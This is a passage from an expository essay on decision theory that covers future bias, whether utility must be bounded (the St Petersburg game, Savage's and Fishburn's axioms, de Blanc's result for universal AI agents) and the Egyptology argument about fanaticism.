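Perhaps, then, the justification lies in how she is related to her past and future selves. The philosopher Karhu suggests that her future experiences depend on her present state of mind, while her past experiences do not. That difference is real, but it doesn't obviously give her a reason to care more about her future experiences. A teacher shapes her students' beliefs, as her own teachers shaped hers, and this is no reason for her to care more about her students' welfare than about her teachers'.

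### Evolution

The bias may have an explanation that does not justify it. James Maclaurin and Heather Dyke argued in 2002 that natural selection would favour creatures that worry about future harms, because worrying can help them avoid those harms but can't undo a past injury. Worry can be useful without being precisely tuned, which would explain why people also dread pains they can't prevent. *Bias Towards the Future* describes other research on whether the bias arises because people cannot affect the past, because of their beliefs about time, or because time seems to them to pass.

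An evolutionary explanation of future bias does not clearly support either side. It shows why the bias would be useful, but selection may also have favoured a preference for immediate rewards, which most philosophers reject. It also weakens the main evidence for the bias, the strong feeling that the patient is right to hope his operation is over. That feeling is weak evidence if people would have it whether or not the hope was rational. But an evolutionary origin does not make the bias a mistake, and someone who thinks that preferences need no justification can accept it.

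### Does an agent have to agree with its past self?

The arguments from certain loss assume that a person's preferences on Monday and on Wednesday should be consistent. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this. In his view, whether someone is rational now depends only on their present state of mind, so their attitudes yesterday have no more bearing on it than another person's. If he is right, the patient with the pills decides reasonably on both days, and the extra minute of pain is just an unfortunate result.

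Hedden also points out that rules linking a person's attitudes over time depend on who counts as the same person. Philosophers disagree about whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, but it seems we can judge whether the person who steps out is rational without settling that question.

This fits how we regard most changes of preference. A young woman who cares most about her career and later cares most about her family may lose money by reversing earlier decisions, but nobody thinks she is irrational. Dougherty replies that the woman no longer agrees with her younger self, whereas the patient approves of future bias on both days. On Monday, the patient already thinks that on Wednesday it will be right to stop caring about Tuesday's pain.

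Podgorski develops this reply into an argument that even Hedden could accept, because it criticises the patient only for what she thinks on Monday. If future bias commits her to endorsing the same bias on Wednesday, then on Monday she endorses a set of preferences that will lead her to suffer an extra minute of pain for nothing. But it is hard to say what endorsing a preference means. It can't mean believing the preference is rational, because someone could have good evidence for that belief even if it were false. It can't mean wanting to have the preference either. From her standpoint on Monday, the patient would do better to wake up on Wednesday without future bias, because she would then refuse Help Late.

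Pettigrew gives another reason not to call her irrational. In his view, preferences that lead to a guaranteed loss are irrational only if some other set of preferences would serve the person better from each of her points of view, whatever choices she faced. Neutral preferences would spare the patient a minute of pain in Dougherty's hospital, but in other situations they would lead her to make choices that are worse by the standards she has at the time.

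The patient can therefore keep her hope without basing every decision on it. On Wednesday morning, it is natural for her to hope that the long operation is over. Taking Help Late makes her worse off in the pill case, but the hope itself does not. If she knows on Monday that she will be offered Help Late, and can ask the nurse not to bring it, she should.

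## Why assume that utility is bounded, and what does it cost?

When lifetime utility is a sum, past pain doesn't affect a person's choices because it adds the same amount to every option. If total utility has a ceiling, however, someone close to it has little left to gain, so how well her life has gone so far can affect which risks she should take now. Many decision theorists nevertheless assume that utility is *bounded*, meaning that it never rises above some fixed number or falls below another. Some reasons for this assumption come from the theory of gambles and Savage's axioms, and the study of anticipation provides another.

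### Gambles without a finite value

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is then 2ⁿ, so every possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected prize:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

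The sum is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. If a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has a utility of n, the game has an expected utility of 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, the same as $4 for certain.

This deals with the original prizes but not with larger ones. For the same player, prizes of $4, $16, $256 and $65,536 have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a game that continues this way again has infinite expected utility. One can rebuild the game for any unbounded utility function, because for every n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If utility never exceeds some number B, no gamble can have an expected utility greater than B.

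When utility is unbounded in both directions, a gamble may have no expected utility. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, gaining 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, losing 4 if it happens on the second, gaining 8 if it happens on the third, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives +1, −1, +1, −1, and so on, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. An agent that ranks options by expected utility cannot compare this gamble with any other option.

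Infinite expected utility also causes trouble. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, reports an argument by Russell and Isaacs about two St Petersburg games with separate coins. Any prize from the first game is finite, so a player who learned the result would prefer the second game, whose expected utility is infinite. Since this is true of every possible result, it seems she should prefer the second game even before learning it, although the two games have exactly the same odds.

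An agent with unbounded utility also faces a problem with finite prizes, which Wilkinson calls *fanaticism*. However small a chance is, some prize is large enough to make that chance better than a certain, modest good. If every life saved counts equally, a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a million people is better than saving one person for sure. With bounded utility, a one-in-a-million chance of a gain adds at most a millionth of the difference between the lower and upper bounds to expected utility.

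### Every computable world

De Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that an agent with sufficiently broad beliefs faces such a gamble whatever it does.

At each step his agent acts and then receives a perception from its environment. It does not know which environment it is in, and it gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. A computable rule sets a minimum for each of these probabilities, such as 1/2ⁱ for the i-th program on a list. The agent's utility depends on its whole endless sequence of perceptions. For any number, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

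De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also unbounded from below in the same way, the expected utility is always undefined.

The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list produces. B exceeds each computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs an environment where the agent's perceptions have a utility at least as large as the number the program produces, whatever the agent does. The minimum probability of each environment is computable, so these probabilities cannot shrink fast enough to offset the growth in utility. Utility multiplied by probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot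 converge to a finite value. This remains true however much the agent has experienced, because all these environments can be made to agree with what it has seen so far.

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound utility, but he mentions others. The agent could rule out some computable environments. Its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, as Hibbard proposes, but expected utility may or may not be finite then. The agent could also have a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if a sequence's utility is the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected value.

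Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a similar agent with a wide choice of utility functions. To guarantee that the agent has a best policy, they require utility to be *continuous*, which means that longer stretches of a history determine its utility more and more closely. Their agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, so any continuous utility function is bounded.

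Boundedness alone does not guarantee a best policy. In one of their examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Its utility never exceeds 1, but whichever step it chooses, pressing one step later would earn more.

### What Savage's axioms imply

Savage's axioms also imply that utility is bounded, which he did not know when he first published them. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn later proved it. The first six axioms settle how the agent should rank acts with finitely many consequences, and they allow utility to be unbounded. The seventh covers acts with infinitely many consequences, and implies that one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as each consequence the other could have.

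Suppose utility has no upper limit. We can then define an act f, as in the St Petersburg game, with consequences worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This act is better than any single consequence. To see why, we can replace every consequence of f worth more than 2ⁿ with the one worth 2ⁿ. The new act has finitely many consequences and an expected utility of n + 1, which exceeds the utility of any given consequence if n is large enough. Since f is at least as good as the new act, it is also better than that consequence.

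Now let g be the same as f, except that the consequence in the first event is worth 3 instead of 2. By the same reasoning, g is better than any single consequence. Each act is therefore better than everything the other could lead to, so by the seventh postulate they are equally good. But g is better than f in an event with a probability of 1/2 and identical to it everywhere else, so by the sure-thing principle g is strictly better. These conclusions contradict each other, so utility must have an upper limit. The same argument with losses shows that it must also have a lower limit.

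### Looking forward to looking forward

On Monday, someone may enjoy thinking about Friday's party, and also about how much she will enjoy looking forward to it on Thursday. Thursday's pleasure may itself depend on what she then expects to feel later. If the value of each day includes part of the value of the next, and there is no fixed last day, we need to know whether these values are well defined. Let V_t be the value of period t, r_t the utility of that period taken by itself, and g the weight on the value of the next period. Then

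V_t = r_t + g × E[V_{t+1}],

where E is the average over everything that might happen.

Suppose r_t is always within M of zero and g is at least 0 but less than 1. If we keep replacing each later value by its own formula, V_t becomes the expected value of r_t + g × r_{t+1} + g² × r_{t+2} + …, which cannot be further from zero than

M × (1 + g + g² + …) = M/(1 − g).

With M = 1 and g = 0.9, every value lies between −10 and 10. The formula also has only one bounded solution. If there were two, the difference between them today would be 0.9 times their average difference tomorrow. The largest difference would then be at most 0.9 times itself, so it must be zero.

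If values need not be bounded, the formula also has strange solutions. Suppose nothing good or bad ever happens, so r_t is always 0. The sensible solution is a value of 0 every day. But the formula also allows a value of 1 today, 1.11 tomorrow, 1.23 the day after, and so on forever. The agent would be happy today only because it expected to be happier tomorrow.

The utility of a period includes the feelings that come from the agent's beliefs, so r_t = u(s_t, a_t) + f(b_t, a_t), and both terms must be bounded. The model patient's dread meets this condition because it never lowers her utility by more than 0.4. If her dread were instead log₂ of 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability she assigns to being ill, it would be 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.999. It would grow without limit as she approached certainty, even if the illness did only limited harm.

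Anticipation can also make g too large. Suppose an agent gives tomorrow's value a weight of 0.9 in its plans and gets another 0.2 of that value today from looking forward to it. The total weight is 1.1, so a life with a utility of 1 every day is worth 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + …, which has no finite total. Limiting each day's utility is therefore not enough without also limiting how much each day's value adds to the value of the day before. The standard model that Wyeth and Hutter generalise meets both conditions, since its set of rewards is finite and the weights on them have a finite sum.

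This solution bounds the agent's total utility but still adds up the periods, so the past still cancels out. However, it makes later experience count for less. If g is 0.9, an experience 50 periods away has about 0.5 per cent of the weight of the same experience today. A person might accept this for her own pleasures, but it is harder to accept if r_t measures everybody's welfare, because people's lives would then matter less just for coming later. Those who want to count all welfare equally but keep total utility bounded need a function that flattens as the total grows.

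### Axioms without a ceiling

Fishburn's proof depends on the act f. Savage's theory includes f because it requires preferences over every conceivable act, even those involving impossible kinds of disappointment. An agent that does not have to rank every conceivable act can have unbounded utility.

Fishburn himself developed this option in *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975), which gives axioms for preferences over a limited set of gambles, all with finite expected utility. Some of these gambles can have infinitely many outcomes even though utility is unbounded. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extends Savage's theory with a condition called truncation-continuity, which lets the theory include gambles that follow a normal distribution, which has no largest or smallest value. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*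 instead drops the requirement that the agent be able to compare every pair of decisions.

Richard Kennaway argues that boundedness comes from a defect in how Savage's axioms handle infinite gambles. His revision begins with acts that have finitely many consequences and adds others only as limits of these. Every set of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies his, but his axioms allow unbounded utility as well. One of his examples is a St Petersburg game with prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's axioms exclude it because its prizes have no upper limit, even though it has a finite expected utility of 2.

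Kennaway's system also has a drawback. The ordinary St Petersburg game has infinite value in it, and so does the same game with 1 added to every prize. The agent is indifferent between the two games although the second always pays more, so the sure-thing principle fails for them. The version that alternates between gains and losses has no value, and Kennaway leaves it out.

Axioms for unbounded utility can therefore be consistent, and Savage's theorem alone is a weak reason to accept a bound. The essay *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives its conclusions from the assumption that the agent has preferences over all probability distributions over outcomes, and its author agrees that one can reasonably reject that assumption.

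It is harder to avoid de Blanc's result by limiting which gambles an agent must rank. An agent doesn't have to rank a St Petersburg game that nobody offers it, but it does have to choose a policy. If it gives some probability to every computable environment, and its utility is unbounded in de Blanc's sense, every policy is a gamble without a finite value. To exclude these gambles, the agent must rule out some of those environments, and it needs a reason to be certain that they are not real.

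### Refusing any improvement

Many people also find a ceiling implausible in its own right, especially for moral value. If saving a life is good, it seems to remain just as good however many lives others have already saved. Suppose the utility of a total welfare of W, where W is at least 0, is

u(W) = W/(1 + W),

which rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. An agent that is sure of a total of 99 has a utility of 0.99. It would refuse to exchange this for a 99 per cent chance of any larger total, however large, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, because the exchange would always be worth less than 0.99.

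Wilkinson describes an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that avoiding fanaticism requires some refusal of this kind. Someone starts with a modest good for certain and is repeatedly offered a slightly lower chance of a far larger prize. If every such trade is an improvement, then after enough trades a minute chance of an enormous prize is better than the original certainty. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to refuse one of the trades, however large the prize, or give up transitivity. It is uncomfortable to refuse a 1 per cent risk when the possible benefits are unlimited, but it is also uncomfortable to risk everything on a one-in-a-trillion chance.

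### When the past changes the choice

A ceiling on total welfare has a more surprising consequence, which appears when an agent with the same utility function, u(W) = W/(1 + W), must choose between a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of gaining 4 or nothing.

| Welfare so far | Utility of the sure gain | Expected utility of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | sure gain |
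| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | neither |
| 9 | 0.909 | 0.914 | gamble |

An agent with no past welfare takes the sure gain, but the same agent with a past welfare of 9 takes the gamble, even though the options add the same amounts of welfare in both cases. The agent becomes less cautious as its past improves because the utility function bends sharply near zero and is straighter further up. This differs from habit and memory, because past welfare here doesn't change how much welfare the agent gets from later events.

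Some utility functions with a ceiling do not have this problem. One is u(W) = 1 − exp(−W), where exp(−W) is about 0.37 to the power of W. Its distance from the ceiling is exp(−W). A past total of P multiplies every such distance by exp(−P), so a known past doesn't change how the agent ranks the options. With no past total, the sure gain leaves the agent 0.368 below the ceiling and the gamble leaves it 0.509 below on average. With a past total of 9, both distances are about 8,100 times smaller, and the sure gain is still better.

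But this function has no lower bound. At a total welfare of −10, utility is about −22,000. Suppose an agent starts from zero and faces a gamble with a 1/2 chance of lowering its welfare by about 0.7 units, a 1/4 chance of lowering it by 1.4, a 1/8 chance of lowering it by 2.1, and so on. The expected loss of welfare is only about 1.4 units, but the expected utility is minus infinity, so the St Petersburg problem arises again for losses.

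If welfare can rise and fall without limit and the agent's rankings ignore a known past, no utility function that rises with welfare is bounded both above and below. Utility rises by one step when welfare goes from 0 to 1 and by another when it goes from 1 to 2. The ratio between these steps determines what chance of gaining 2, with no gain otherwise, is as good as a sure gain of 1. That chance must be the same if the agent already has 10, or −10, so each step must be the same multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 1, the steps are equal and utility has neither a floor nor a ceiling. If it is less than 1, the steps grow on the way down, so there is no floor. If it is more than 1, they grow on the way up, so there is no ceiling.

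If an agent's utility depends only on total welfare, W, it therefore cannot be bounded both above and below and also ignore the past in every choice, unless welfare itself has limits. If welfare can never fall below zero, as some people believe of a life worth living, the utility function 1 − exp(−W) is bounded and still ignores a known past.

### Ancient Egypt

An altruist with the utility function W/(1 + W), where W is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, has to consider the distant past. Suppose she thinks past welfare is equally likely to have been 0 or 9. She then takes the sure gain, because its expected utility is 0.705 and the gamble's is 0.657. If a historian told her that past welfare was 9, she would switch to the gamble. Finding out which figure is right would therefore be worth about 0.003 in utility to her, although nothing she does can affect anyone in the past.

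Philosophers first used an objection of this kind against the view that we should maximise average welfare. Under that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on whether the child would raise the average, which depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit found this absurd in the 1980s. The corresponding *Egyptology argument* for fanaticism uses transitivity and two other principles, which together seem to imply fanaticism. *Separability* is the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options should not change which is better. *Stochastic dominance* is the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

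Russell objected in 2023, drawing on earlier results, including Goodsell's, that these premises are inconsistent. Suppose option H gives you a St Petersburg game if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and option T does the reverse. The two have the same odds, so they are equally good. Now suppose both options also come with a further benefit, in an unaffected part of the world, that always equals the payout of H.

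| Chance | H with the added benefit | T with the added benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 16 |

The remaining rows follow the same pattern. The second option is now better by stochastic dominance, although the same benefit was added to two equally good options. So if fanaticism is true, separability fails. But the argument for fanaticism uses separability as a premise, so it cannot be sound.

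Wilkinson replies that the example depends on a correlation. The added benefit is large exactly when H turns out well, whereas what happened in Egypt normally has no connection with the outcomes of our choices. He therefore limits separability to added events that are probabilistically independent of both options. Russell had considered limiting it instead to events with finitely many possible values. Wilkinson thinks this leaves out too much, because the value of what happened in ancient Egypt might lie anywhere in a range, and our choices should not depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game.

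The weaker principle still supports a new argument. Compare a sure gain of 1 with a 1 per cent chance of a very large gain, and suppose the value of events in ancient Egypt is uncertain over a very wide range in both directions. If the range is wide enough, then for any given level, the total value is at least as likely to exceed that level with the risky option as with the safe one, and for some levels it is more likely. The risky option is then better by stochastic dominance. By separability for independent events, it must also be better when there is no uncertainty about Egypt. The same reasoning applies to any chance above zero.

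An agent with bounded utility accepts the first half of this argument but not the second. It takes the risk if it is uncertain enough about Egypt, but may refuse if it knows what happened there. The utility function 1 − exp(−W) doesn't avoid the problem, because with such wide uncertainty both options can have an expected utility of minus infinity.

Wilkinson supports his principle with a restricted version of the sure-thing principle. Once we know what happened in Egypt, we face the same two options with a constant amount added to every outcome. If one option is better in every such case, he argues, it is better overall. An agent with bounded utility can accept this but denies the further assumption that adding a constant amount to every outcome never changes which option is better. Wilkinson defends that assumption by suggesting that differences in value are more fundamental than absolute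 levels, and allows that one may disagree. The table of choices between a sure gain and a gamble illustrates this disagreement, so his defence is unlikely to persuade someone who already accepts a ceiling on utility.

The principle has implications beyond fanaticism. Wilkinson notes that, combined with stochastic dominance, it requires agents to follow expected value theory in almost every case, which leaves hardly any room for caution about welfare. If it is reasonable to prefer saving 10 people for certain to an even chance of saving 21 or none, there is reason to doubt the principle even without considering tiny probabilities.

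### How large is the effect?

Defenders of bounded utility can reply that the past will hardly ever matter in practice if utility approaches its ceiling slowly enough. Let utility be W/(K + W), where K is the total welfare at which utility reaches half its maximum. An agent choosing between a sure gain of s and an even chance of 4s or nothing takes the gamble exactly when K + W is more than 2s. In the earlier table both K and s were 1, so the choice depended on whether W was more than 1. If K is a billion, past welfare can change the choice only when s is more than half a billion, so an agent with s = 1 takes the gamble whatever happened in the past.

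The reply is weaker for the gambles that a ceiling is supposed to control. An agent with this utility function will give up a sure gain of 1 for a small chance of an enormous prize only if the chance is more than 1/(K + W + 1), so it accepts longer odds when past welfare is greater. If K is a billion, the threshold is about one in a billion with no past welfare and about one in ten billion with past welfare of nine billion. Still, people can seldom estimate such small chances to within a factor of ten, so uncertainty about the odds will usually matter more than uncertainty about past welfare.

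The agent could instead apply its utility function only to future welfare. It would then never need to know how much welfare it had in the past, but its preferences would change over time. Suppose it will certainly gain 9 units of welfare tomorrow, and the day after must choose between a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of 4 or nothing. With the utility function W/(1 + W), where W is future welfare, it prefers the gamble today, because the 9 is still in the future. When it has to choose, the 9 is in the past and no longer counts, so it takes the sure gain. It is in the same position as the cautious patient in Dougherty's hospital, who stopped counting Tuesday's pain on Wednesday, and it would do better by today's standards if it could commit to the gamble in advance.
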